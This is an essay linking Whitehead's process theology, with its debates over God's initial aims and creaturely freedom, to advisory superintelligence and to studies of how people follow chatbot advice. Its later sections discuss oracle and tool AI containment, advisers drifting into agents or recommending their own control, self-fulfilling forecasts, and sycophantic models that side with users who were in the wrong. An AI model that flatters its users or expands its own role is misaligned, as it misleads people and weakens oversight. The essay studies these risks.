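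Cobb argues that God gives creatures their freedom. A decision that is fixed by the past or merely random cannot be a responsible choice. Whitehead adds possibilities that the past did not settle, which attract the occasion and are ordered by how far it could suitably go beyond its situation. Cobb says that without these possibilities there would be nothing to decide about. He adds that the decision may be "self-damning", which answers Neville's other complaint, at least for the moment of choice.

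This is the best case for the compulsory aim, but it supports God's offering possibilities better than it supports God's preferring one of them. The reader who can think only of an angry answer becomes freer when a frank explanation also seems possible. It is less clear that the reader's freedom also requires God to prefer the explanation.

By then Ford had a new proposal, in which the past is what is already settled, the present is the occasion now deciding, and God is the activity of the future. God keeps adjusting the possibilities for each region of space and time as new facts come in, and unifies them as far as possible without arbitrarily choosing one outcome over another. The region then passes to a present occasion, which chooses the outcome. The creativity there "is first God's, now mine", so God and the creature never act in the same place at the same time.

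Neville (1981), in *Concerning Creativity and God*, replied that this makes matters worse. If God arranges the possibilities down to the last step, creatures can do "hardly more than ratify" the arrangement. For Neville, a person is free only if they make the final decision themselves and can choose freely among significant options. He thought that Ford and other process theologians handed human freedom "a stacked deck", and that Cobb's vaguer lure was still an imposition from outside, on a divine scale.

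The strength of this objection depends on how much remains open at the last step. Neville is right if the meeting is already settled and the reader chooses only the greeting, but a reader who must still choose between a meeting and an insult has a great deal left to decide. Ford's claim that God unifies the possibilities as far as possible suggests that very little is left open, though his belief that creatures can choose evil requires much more. In the later and friendlier *Lewis S. Ford's Theology*, Neville (1998) says that Ford's future possibilities are always somewhat vague, which leaves a creature enough responsibility "to sin or at least choose stupidly". Neville himself thinks people can recognise better and worse possibilities without an initial aim from God, as long as the future is attractive.

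### Neville's alternative

Neville holds that God creates everything definite, including whatever is spontaneous in a person's decisions, so God is not a separate party who could interfere with them. When the reader decides to write a frank explanation, God's creating and the reader's deciding are a single act. Neville says God's decision never displaces or modifies what the creature would otherwise have decided.

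Ford objects that such a creature can't create itself, because its activity is also part of what God creates. Hartshorne argues that if our freedom is identical with God's, then God decides both how we suffer and how God suffers, which he finds sadistic and masochistic. Neville replies that this would be true if God were like a person, only bigger. He accepts that God is no more and no less responsible for evil than for good. His view does avoid making God an overbearing parent, but readers who wanted their decisions to be theirs alone may feel that they have lost more than they gained.

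A more useful question is whether each moment needs a new aim at all. Neville's account of human freedom does without the initial aim, as Ford (1975) notes in *A Review of Robert Cummings Neville, The Cosmology of Freedom*. In Neville's book, the self lasts through time, and its earlier moments make commitments on behalf of later ones. Ford admits that most philosophers will find this easier to accept, since it doesn't require every event in nature to be a subject or require God to start each one. But he thinks it passes over the hard question of how a self that is new in every moment can arise out of nothing, a question he credits Sartre with seeing.

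The question is hard only for someone who believes that the self is new in every moment. Ford's best argument for the compulsory aim therefore depends on Whitehead's view that a new subject forms several times a second. Someone who thinks that a person lasts for days can say that Thursday's decision starts from the purposes that person had on Monday.

### Aims from other creatures

Cobb keeps Whitehead's momentary occasions but lets earlier moments help set a new moment's aim. People often want something from a future moment, their own or someone else's. The friend who wrote the unfair letter may have hoped that the reader would feel ashamed and apologise. In Cobb's account, this hope reaches the reader's moment in the same way as God's aim does, and the moment to some degree shares it. The moment also feels what the reader intended a second ago, perhaps to finish the page before getting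 angry.

The occasion then has several aims for itself, of which God's is still by far the most important. It has to combine or adapt them, and Cobb holds it ultimately responsible for the result. He says that including several aims departs from Whitehead, who seems to derive the first stage of the aim from God alone.

Cobb worked this out before Neville's paper appeared, but he had already accepted part of Neville's case. He makes less distinction than Whitehead between the aim and the rest of what an occasion receives, so God's aim becomes one datum among others. If that aim is also by far the weightiest datum, Neville can say that God is the greatest limit on the creature. Cobb's version does give the creature more to decide, since the creature has to settle conflicts between purposes as well as choose how to carry one out.

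More sources of aims don't always mean more freedom, though. If the aims the reader gets from family, friends and habit are all to hit back, God's aim may be the only alternative. In Cobb's example, a person raised to defend racial segregation inherits many aims that offer very little choice.

It is also unclear how the occasion combines its aims. Whitehead gave each occasion an aim to hold its many feelings together, and an occasion with five aims needs something to hold those aims together. Cobb could say that God's aim does so, since he describes it as in some respects prior to the others. But the more God's aim organises the others, the closer Cobb's account comes to Whitehead's, in which the aim has a single source.

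### Whitehead without God

Sherburne (1967), in *Whitehead without God*, removes the divine source. He finds that God does three jobs in Whitehead's system: preserving the past, holding the possibilities and supplying the aims. He argues that God can't consistently do the first and isn't needed for any of them.

The argument about the past concerns William Christian's view that a finished occasion is no longer actual, so a new occasion can feel it only because God has kept it. Sherburne asks how God could have kept it, since nothing else could feel it while it was forming, and once it had finished it was no longer actual for God either. Sherburne proposes instead that each occasion feels only its immediate neighbours in the past, which are still actual when it begins. This also explains why no archaeologist has ever directly felt the pyramid builder Cheops making a decision in 2900 BC. If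 God made the past available to new occasions, God could presumably have given an archaeologist that experience.

Ford replied in 1977 that the difficulty doesn't exist, because when an occasion perishes only its becoming ends, and the finished fact persists for as long as it has effects. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it concedes that the past can influence the present without God's help. Ford thought the need for God depended entirely on the aims, and that Whitehead's system could work without God if there were a good account of where else they came from.

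In Sherburne's brief account, each new occasion has a dominant predecessor, and its feeling of that predecessor is its aim. Other past occasions influence it indirectly. In a simple setting such as a stone, they offer no real alternatives, so the occasion repeats what came before, and that repetition is the order we see in nature. In a brain, many of them contribute hunger, sights, sounds and traces of memory. The reader's present moment inherits the annoyance of the moment before, but the memory of a holiday with the friend may also influence it, and the two together can produce a reply that neither would have produced alone. Standards of value also come from past occasions, through their frustrations or their eagerness to continue.

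In his later essay, Sherburne adds that every occasion tends towards beauty by its own nature. Larger patterns of order grow from these occasions without a central purpose directing them, then spread and eventually decay, as the kingdoms of ancient Egypt did. The tendency towards beauty has no further explanation, but neither does the original ordering made by Whitehead's God.

### Ford's objections to Sherburne

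Ford asks what makes one predecessor dominant. Being in the same place a moment earlier can't be the criterion, because relativity allows no single correct answer to what counts as the same place. The dominant predecessor might be the previous member of the same series, as with moments in one person's life. But then every occasion would need to belong to a series, and these series would have to last forever, like Leibniz's monads. Yet Whitehead describes occasions in empty space that belong to no series. If instead all past occasions contributed in proportion to their influence, the unity of the aim would be an accident.

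These are serious objections to a theory meant to cover the whole universe. They are much weaker in the human case, where the reader's previous moment is an obvious candidate. If freedom matters chiefly in people, Sherburne could accept a rougher account of electrons, but Whitehead could not.

Ford's other main objection is that an aim taken from a predecessor would promote repetition rather than novelty, and that mixing in other influences only reshuffles possibilities already in the world. But much of what people call new is a reshuffling. The composer's unheard chord may consist of notes that everyone has heard. Ford can reply that the chord's pattern is still new and needs a source.

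Sherburne answers this with an argument from Whitehead's *Science and the Modern World*. All possibilities are related to one another, so if a single occasion realises one of them, the whole realm has a place in the actual world. A particular turquoise, for instance, has a definite relation to every four-sided figure. Ford replies that pea green has exactly the same relation to those figures. Since the relation holds for any colour, it can't guarantee that turquoise in particular has a place anywhere, and the same is true of the new chord. Ford has the stronger argument, at least for people who think that possibilities need to be somewhere.

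An occasion might instead invent its own pattern of organisation, with no aim from anyone. This would leave the most for the creature to decide. Ford rejects it because the pattern would then come from nothing and couldn't be completely explained. Yet he doesn't ask for a complete explanation of the occasion's final decision, for which the occasion itself is the reason. He needs a reason to treat the beginning differently, and the one he has is that nobody exists yet to decide.

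The debate continued after both papers. Allan (2010), in *In Defense of Secularizing Whitehead*, argued against Ford that God is unnecessary to *Process and Reality* and damages its coherence. Cobb (2016), in *Whitehead, God, and a Contemporary Rift Among Whiteheadians*, was still considering whether the two camps could come together.

### What the creature is left to decide

Suppose the reader of the unfair letter has been resentful for years. If God is the only source of aims, the reader's moment begins with a purpose beyond the resentment, and the reader decides how much of that purpose to keep. In Cobb's version, the same purpose comes with the reader's old grudge and the friend's hopes, and the reader decides what to make of the mixture. In Sherburne's version, the moment begins with the previous moment's aim, which was probably revenge. No one outside the world is pressing the reader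 to do anything, but the reader may have no other aim to choose unless a memory or a noise at the door introduces one.

Neville's complaint about the overbearing parent therefore supports Sherburne's view, in which no single agent has a preference about every outcome. Neville's demand for freedom to choose among significant options can count against Sherburne, because a source beyond the past can offer options that the past doesn't. God could satisfy both the complaint and the demand only by offering possibilities without preferring any of them. Whitehead rules this out, since his God feels drawn to some possibilities and averse to others. Ford also argues that an occasion with no sense of better and worse could only choose blindly.

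The preference also lets God coordinate creatures. If one source supplies both friends with aims, the reader's aim to suggest a meeting can fit the friend's aim to accept. This still happens in Cobb's version, though with more interference. In Sherburne's, the friends have to coordinate by themselves, and any understanding they reach is their own achievement.

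## How closely would an advisory superintelligence resemble Whitehead's God?

Suppose the reader of the unfair letter asks a superintelligent adviser how to reply. The reader types in the letter and the history of the friendship, and the system returns four options, each with a short account of its probable consequences. The reader could suggest a meeting, write a frank explanation, say nothing, or send the angry answer. The system doesn't write to the friend, and it doesn't stop or punish a reader who sends the angry answer.

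The adviser takes a situation and a standard, ranks the feasible options by that standard, and gives its reasons. It never carries out an option, orders anyone to take one, or attaches a penalty to one. It may still warn that the angry answer will probably end the friendship, since this describes a natural consequence, which Baldwin counted as persuasion. But refusing to help anyone who sent such letters would be a penalty.

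This specification leaves three important questions open: who sets the standard, how many options the reader sees, and what happens if the reader doesn't choose.

### Oracles, tools and the Scientist AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an advisory system called an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They wanted a way to use a superintelligence whose goals might be flawed, but found that even an oracle is hard to control.

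In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described something closer to the letter-reader's adviser. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definition. A "tool" AI works out which action would maximise some quantity P, then reports that action, its likely effects, and other actions that would also score well. An "agent" AI makes the same calculation and carries out the action. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans before either is carried out.

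*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky gives Google Maps as an example of a tool. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, without having a "utility" that it tries to maximise. It also resembles Whitehead's God in one small way. When a driver misses the recommended turning, it gives the best route from the car's new position, much as God gives an occasion that follows a refusal the best aim for its new situation.

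In a recent proposal along these lines, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and compared it with the earlier oracles. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world. Their system would have the intelligence but no goals, and would act only by giving probabilities. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio, a computer scientist, launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an AI that serves the public interest.

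Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal safety argument for the central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). The training data separates "someone said x" from "x", so the Predictor can learn from what people write without learning to imitate them. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in the outcomes.

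They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The chance that training produces one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share by accident. With invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small, and nobody has yet measured either for a full-scale system. It covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of it. LawZero is still developing the system.

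### Would it stay an adviser?

A common objection to all these proposals is that people will turn advisers into agents, which they could do without changing the adviser. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a user who builds a program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the answers. The letter's reader could similarly connect the list to an email account and have the top-ranked reply sent automatically, so that nobody chooses a reply even though the ranking is unchanged.

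The adviser might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a person's goal makes good use of all that person's resources, and the most powerful of these is the AI itself. The top option for the letter might then be to let the system handle the whole correspondence. The specification stops the adviser from acting but still lets it rank that option first.

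Commercial pressure also pushes developers from advisers toward agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that advisers are less capable and less valuable than agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them, and that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Even LawZero, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists agentic extensions among its current research, though it would put any actions in separate code that people can audit. For public use, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests banning questions about how agents would behave. This would block the simplest route from adviser to agent, but it would also prevent the reader from asking what a wise friend would write.

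Whitehead's God can't switch from advising to acting, because God has no means of doing anything directly, even posting a letter. An advisory superintelligence is held back only by a rule, which its owners can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

### Advice arrives late

Even if the system remains an adviser, its list differs from an initial aim mainly because it reaches someone who already exists. The reader already felt hurt, and fond of the friend, before opening the laptop, and can weigh the list against both feelings. An initial aim helps to bring the chooser into being, so there is no earlier chooser to weigh it.

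In Whitehead's terms, the list is a set of propositions that reach the reader from the past. By the time the reader takes in the top line, the events in the computer and on the screen are over, and the reader's new moment feels them as settled facts, like the letter on the desk. The top line joins a possibility, a meeting, to two actual people. It may attract the reader and so act as a lure, but so could the same suggestion from a neighbour. The reader's moment also has its own initial aim, which already bears on what to do with the list. The best thing for that moment might be to follow the advice, or to shut the laptop and go for a walk.

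In Cobb's account, an initial aim also passes on some of God's desire that it come true. LawZero wants the Predictor to be disinterested for the sake of safety, so it should have no such desire to pass on. The reader could learn from it that a meeting would probably go well and still have no wish to arrange one. A sister who urges the reader to go is closer to Whitehead's God in this respect, because she also conveys her own desire for the meeting to happen.

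### Reach and knowledge

God's aims reach every occasion, including those in electrons, and in a human life they arrive several times a second. The adviser reaches only people who stop to ask, and few people consult anything when they first get angry. Its influence could still spread widely among those who do ask. If the friend uses the same system, it can also coordinate the two of them, as a single source of aims can.

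The adviser also knows less about the case. If God's ordering works as a fixed rule, the occasion's past supplies all the facts, whereas the adviser has only a description. Someone who leaves out their own unkind remark from last month will get a good ranking of options for a slightly different quarrel. A superintelligence might guess from the tone that something was missing, but it could guess wrongly. Bengio and colleagues accept that even an honest Predictor makes mistakes if it has too little data or starts from bad assumptions.

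In other ways the Predictor is surprisingly like a God with a fixed rule. It carries nothing over from one question to the next, so its answers differ only because the questions do. Ford criticized this kind of God as "an infinitely programmed computer". Without "infinitely", the phrase describes the Predictor quite well.

The Predictor's successive versions roughly parallel the consequent nature. The effects of a version's answers don't change that version, though engineers may add records of those effects to the data for a later one. Each version takes in the past and, once finished, answers questions without changing, rather like one divine occasion in Hartshorne's series. But Hartshorne's God keeps the whole past, while even an enormous dataset leaves out nearly all of it.

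### Who chooses the standard?

Whitehead's God ranks possibilities by intensity, but the Predictor has no standard of its own for ranking them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the Predictor can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle, but has no goal of upholding it. It gives probabilities, and someone else has to decide which of them matter.

Suppose it gives these forecasts for the letter (the figures are invented):

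| Reply | Chance that the friendship lasts the year | Chance that the reader feels better tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a meeting | 70% | 20% |
| Write a frank explanation | 60% | 50% |
| Say nothing | 50% | 30% |
| Send the angry answer | 10% | 60% |

If the standard is the friendship, the meeting ranks first and the angry answer last. The two swap places if the standard is relief tonight, even though the forecasts are equally honest.

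Neville's complaint about God's values therefore applies to whoever picks the adviser's standard. If the reader picks it, the adviser only serves a purpose the reader already has, whereas God's aim can go beyond that purpose. If a company picks it, the adviser can also point the reader beyond what they currently want, but the reader has to trust the company.

LawZero's safety guardrail shows how designers' values can affect what an AI tells its users. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The system then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, so it withholds the answer. The designers decided what counts as harmful and how much risk to accept. Few people would object to withholding this answer,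 but an adviser with the same guardrail could leave options off its list for reasons the user never sees.

In Whitehead's account, initial aims come only from God, whereas a person could ask several AI advisers, or a relative, for options. Asking more than one helps only if their suggestions differ. Five AI systems trained on the same data and using the same standard to judge options would probably suggest much the same ones.

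### Drafts, menus and a million letters

An AI comes closer to giving initial aims when it influences people before they start to deliberate.

If an email program opens a reply with a draft that suggests a meeting, the user starts from that draft, as an occasion starts from its aim, and must change it to write any other reply. A short menu of suggestions resembles what Whitehead calls graded relevance, because it presents a few possibilities and leaves out the rest. Someone who has followed an adviser's first suggestion every day for ten years may come to want the kind of thing it usually ranks first, so the adviser would then be advising a person it had helped to form.

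None of these is quite an initial aim, since the reader exists before the draft appears and can delete it. They also differ in how well they fit Whitehead's idea of persuasion. McDaniel, who writes on process thought, describes persuasion as offering possibilities that the other person is free to accept, modify or reject. A draft can meet this standard if the reader knows it is only a draft. A short menu fits less well, because the reader can't accept options it leaves out.

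Assumed numbers can illustrate the effects of order and omission. A million people each receive an unfair letter and have ten possible replies. The adviser shows three, and whatever they are, 70 per cent of people pick the first, 20 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third. The friendship survives in 60 per cent of cases after a meeting, 50 per cent after a frank explanation and 30 per cent after silence. One of the seven replies the adviser leaves out, asking a mutual friend to mediate, would save it in 70 per cent of cases.

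| First (70%) | Second (20%) | Third (10%) | Friendships that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Explanation | Silence | 550,000 |
| Silence | Explanation | Meeting | 370,000 |
| Mediation | Meeting | Explanation | 660,000 |

The first total is 55 per cent of a million (0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 30%). Reversing the order lowers the total by 180,000 friendships, even though people still have the same three options. Leaving mediation off the list lowers the total by 110,000 compared with putting it first, and the people who would have chosen it don't know that they have missed anything.

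The adviser gives no commands, and each person could truthfully say that they were free to pick another reply. Yet if people choose independently, the adviser's owner can predict that 700,000 of them, give or take about a thousand, will pick the first reply. Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love*, a blog post from outside process thought, raises the question of whether a wise AI would hide its influence and leave people only the illusion of free will. This adviser can leave its list in plain view, because only someone who compared the results of different lists could see what the order does.

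Showing the three options in random order would remove the adviser's influence over which comes first, but users still wouldn't see the seven missing replies. They would choose each option about a third of the time, and about 467,000 friendships would survive, 83,000 fewer than with the best order. So an adviser that tries to be neutral about order may serve its users worse than one that openly prefers the better reply.

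The example assumes that people choose entirely by position. If a fifth of them ignored the list and spread themselves evenly over all ten replies, moving the meeting from first place to third would still cut its share of choices from 58 per cent to 10 per cent. If people judged each reply on its merits, the order would make no difference. Only trials with real users can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

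### Rankings that make themselves true

So far each reply has had a fixed chance of success, whatever the adviser ranked first, but in practice the advice can change those chances. LawZero gives the example of someone playing for Brazil in the World Cup who also wants to predict the result. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose to make the prediction come true. Forecasters can also affect events they take no part in, since a published election forecast can change how people vote.

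The same could happen with the two friends if both read the adviser's forecast for their meeting. A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of success would relax them enough to make the chance 80 per cent, while a forecast of 20 per cent would put them on their guard and make it 20 per cent. Let f(q) be the true chance of success once they have read the forecast q. A forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, so both forecasts are accurate. An adviser whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other.

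In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI didn't exist or had no effect. This prevents the system from steering events through its forecasts. But the friends have read the forecast. If the chance without any forecast is 50 per cent, telling them so might cheer them up and raise it to 60.

The 2026 design instead involves asking what would happen if the system announced a given figure, then repeating the question for other figures. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If several figures would each come true if announced, Bengio and colleagues have separate code choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would, the code can pick one that would be nearly accurate.

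For the friends, the code might select 80 per cent because a reconciliation is safer than another quarrel. That seems sensible, and it is better to make the choice openly than to leave it to the Predictor, but it is still a choice about what should happen to two people.

The paper discusses forecasts, but ranked lists raise the same problem. Suppose a hundred old classmates ask the adviser for the best day for a reunion, and it ranks Saturday above Friday and Sunday. If seventy of them come on Saturday, that was the best day because most people were there. But if the adviser had ranked Friday first, most would have come then instead. Its ranking would look correct either way, so a perfect record of accuracy couldn't show that the adviser had determined the best day.

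In Whitehead's system this isn't a fault, because God offers an aim so that the occasion may realise it. A forecast, by contrast, is meant to describe what will happen. Once an adviser's rankings become self-fulfilling, the adviser is doing part of what Whitehead's God does, even if nobody designed it to.

### Process thinkers on AI

In Footnotes2Plato's *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence*, Matt Segall, a process philosopher at the California Institute of Integral Studies, is more interested in what people become by relying on machines than in whether machines can think. He draws on work by Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, John Vervaeke and others, who argue that living things can pick out what matters from endless possibilities in a way no computation can. Segall says that, in Whitehead's terms, organisms turn conflicting data into contrasts, which lets them decide.

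If this is right, the adviser has a serious problem, because it must judge what is relevant before it can rank anything. Segall's most vivid evidence is a robot vacuum cleaner that twice ran over dog mess, while a cat crosses its litter box without difficulty. But a household robot's failure is very weak evidence about a superintelligence. By definition, an advisory superintelligence would be far better than any person at seeing what matters in a quarrel between friends, whether or not it did so the way organisms do.

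Segall also worries that the more intelligent machines become, the more people may rely on their decisions and lose some of their own agency. He compares faith in AI with worship of the golden calf. Someone who treated the adviser as a god would stop checking its advice, and so lose much of the benefit of being able to weigh it.

In the interview *A Process-Relational Philosophy View on AI, Intelligence, & Consciousness with Matt Segall*, Bye suggests that emotion, which he connects with Whitehead's idea of the lure, may be what helps organisms sort the relevant from the irrelevant. This is close to the idea of an initial aim, but it is a suggestion about living things, not a plan for a machine.

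*Process-Oriented AI*, a York University dissertation, applies Whitehead to the design of AI. Its abstract describes a system in which human experts supply knowledge of the subject and guide the work throughout, while the machine interprets large amounts of information and responds to their feedback. This is nearly the reverse of an initial aim, because the people provide the purpose and the machine helps carry it out. Neither Segall nor the dissertation's abstract proposes initial aims as a design for an AI adviser.

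The dissertation's machine does fit another part of Whitehead's view. McDaniel stresses that persuasion should be mutual, with each side both offering something and learning from the other. LawZero limits this mutual influence in the Predictor, whose training takes no account of whether people like its answers, because systems that learn from approval tend to flatter. An adviser that its users could persuade would be more like Whitehead's God, who is affected by what creatures do. But it would also be more likely to flatter its users, for example by telling an angry letter-writer that the angry answer was a good idea.

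## What do people do when an AI advises them or orders their options?

An adviser that never acts or gives orders can change the world only through the people who take its advice. In a British trial, about three-quarters of the people who had talked to a chatbot about a personal problem said weeks later that they had followed its advice. Other experiments suggest that many people don't weigh such advice very carefully before following it.

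### The UK trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the trial. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

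The researchers randomly assigned people to nine versions of the conversation. Eight dealt with the chosen problem and differed in whether the model had instructions to stress safety, whether it had instructions to give advice people could act on, and whether it could see the person's answers and other details. In the ninth, the comparison group, people talked about their hobbies.

About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. The hobby figure is so high because the chatbot gave that group advice too, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, without being told to.

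The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore the effect of discussing a problem instead of a hobby. It doesn't measure the effect of having an adviser, because no group went without a chatbot. People who were advised by GPT-4o to walk more or update a CV might have done it anyway.

People followed serious advice nearly as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues used software to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was. Even in the higher grades, more than 60 per cent of people reported following the advice. When the problem was very severe, 62 per cent reported doing so. The researchers worry that people don't adjust their trust to the stakes. That may be right, but a person with a serious problem also has more reason to act, and the advice was mostly harmless. A filter checked every message and replaced the dangerous ones. Without it, 22 of the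 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

The advice didn't make people happier in any lasting way. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

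All the figures on following advice are self-reported, and some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked with either a human or an AI adviser and then made a decision affecting others, with a real incentive attached. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did. This result is compatible with the self-reports, since people may act on advice they sought about their own health and still ignore advice about how generous to be. But liking advice, or even saying that one has followed it, is weaker evidence of influence than behaviour.

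GPT-4o is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might give better advice or might just be more persuasive, and the trial can't show which.

### Do the adviser's reasons matter?

The letter-reader's adviser gives reasons for its ranking so that the reader can check them. This protects the reader only if good reasons are more persuasive than poor ones.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas to test how people respond to an AI's advice. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

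In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did, whichever source people believed it had, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first tried out an adviser called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half absurd advice, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the absurd version far lower. AdviceAI then gave everyone normal advice about a dilemma they had already answered once. The advice shifted both groups' answers equally, so the earlier absurd advice had not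 reduced AdviceAI's influence.

The third study used only selfish advice and varied the reasons given for it. Of its 663 participants, some read that keeping the promise would cost $100 that could pay for education or a better computer. Some read a bare recommendation plus a restatement of the dilemma. Others read that laptops are known to become sentient and that aliens reward shrewd sellers. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and advice with good reasons moved them no further. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

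So people do follow badly justified advice less, at least when the justification is ridiculous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result from another online experiment, in which ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people about equally with and without an argument. In Whitehead's terms, the recommendation seems to act as a lure, and the argument adds little to its influence.

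Another possible explanation is that the good reasons added nothing because everyone already knows what $100 is worth. Reasons might count for more when the adviser knows something the person doesn't, as a superintelligence usually would. But people are also least able to check those reasons. Someone can easily reject an argument about sentient laptops, but would probably miss a subtle mistake about how an estranged friend will react to a letter.

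### Advice that flatters

The person with the unfair letter may also want to hear that the quarrel is entirely the friend's fault, and current chatbots tend to say so. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

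HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The AI replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or unflattering model over eight exchanges.

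After the real conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined cases. When participants in those cases wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

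These experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So they show that flattery and criticism lead to different results, but not how much of the difference comes from each. The live study also ended by measuring participants' intentions, without checking whether they later made up with anyone.

People mostly didn't notice the flattery. According to HealthDay, they rated the flattering and unflattering models as equally objective, but trusted the flattering one more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its adviser on user ratings therefore has a reason to let it flatter, even if the company never set out to make it do so.

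Telling people that advice came from an AI didn't make it less influential. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less but were swayed just as much. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) reports that knowing the source also made no difference when the advice was about honesty. In that experiment, people followed AI advice to be dishonest but not AI advice to be honest, perhaps because the dishonest advice gave them an excuse. Flattery may similarly give people permission to do what they already want.

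The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The reader of the unfair letter might therefore never be asked to consider what the friend was going through when they wrote it. By leaving this out, the adviser could list all four possible replies and still make the angry one look better than it is.

### Advice over several days

Studying the effects of regular advice takes more than one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a model that remembered nothing from day to day. A second group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's model received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

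Most of the changes happened in all three groups. People felt closer to the model each day, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had much less effect than many people expect. On the first day it made people less willing to take advice, though the questionnaire group later caught up. The "memory" model had instructions to personalise but no memories yet that day, so its poor start must have come from something other than knowing too much about people.

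In the UK trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues asked about people's willingness right after each conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. An adviser that knows a lot about someone might seem intrusive at first but still give suggestions that fit that person's life better.

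Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether participants had become gullible. After the fifth session, participants looked at an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible uses than the other groups did. As with the result about sentient laptops, people seem fairly good at rejecting obvious nonsense.

Most worryingly, by the end of the week participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or even an expert. Comfort with asking humans had fallen in the group without personalisation and in the group whose model had a memory. It held steady in the questionnaire group, perhaps because a model that works from a form feels less like a friend. Every participant used a chatbot that week, so it is hard to be sure that the conversations caused the fall.

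The study also covered only five days, whereas an adviser might shape what a person wants over ten years. It shows which way people moved in those five days, but they may have kept moving that way or lost interest by the second week.

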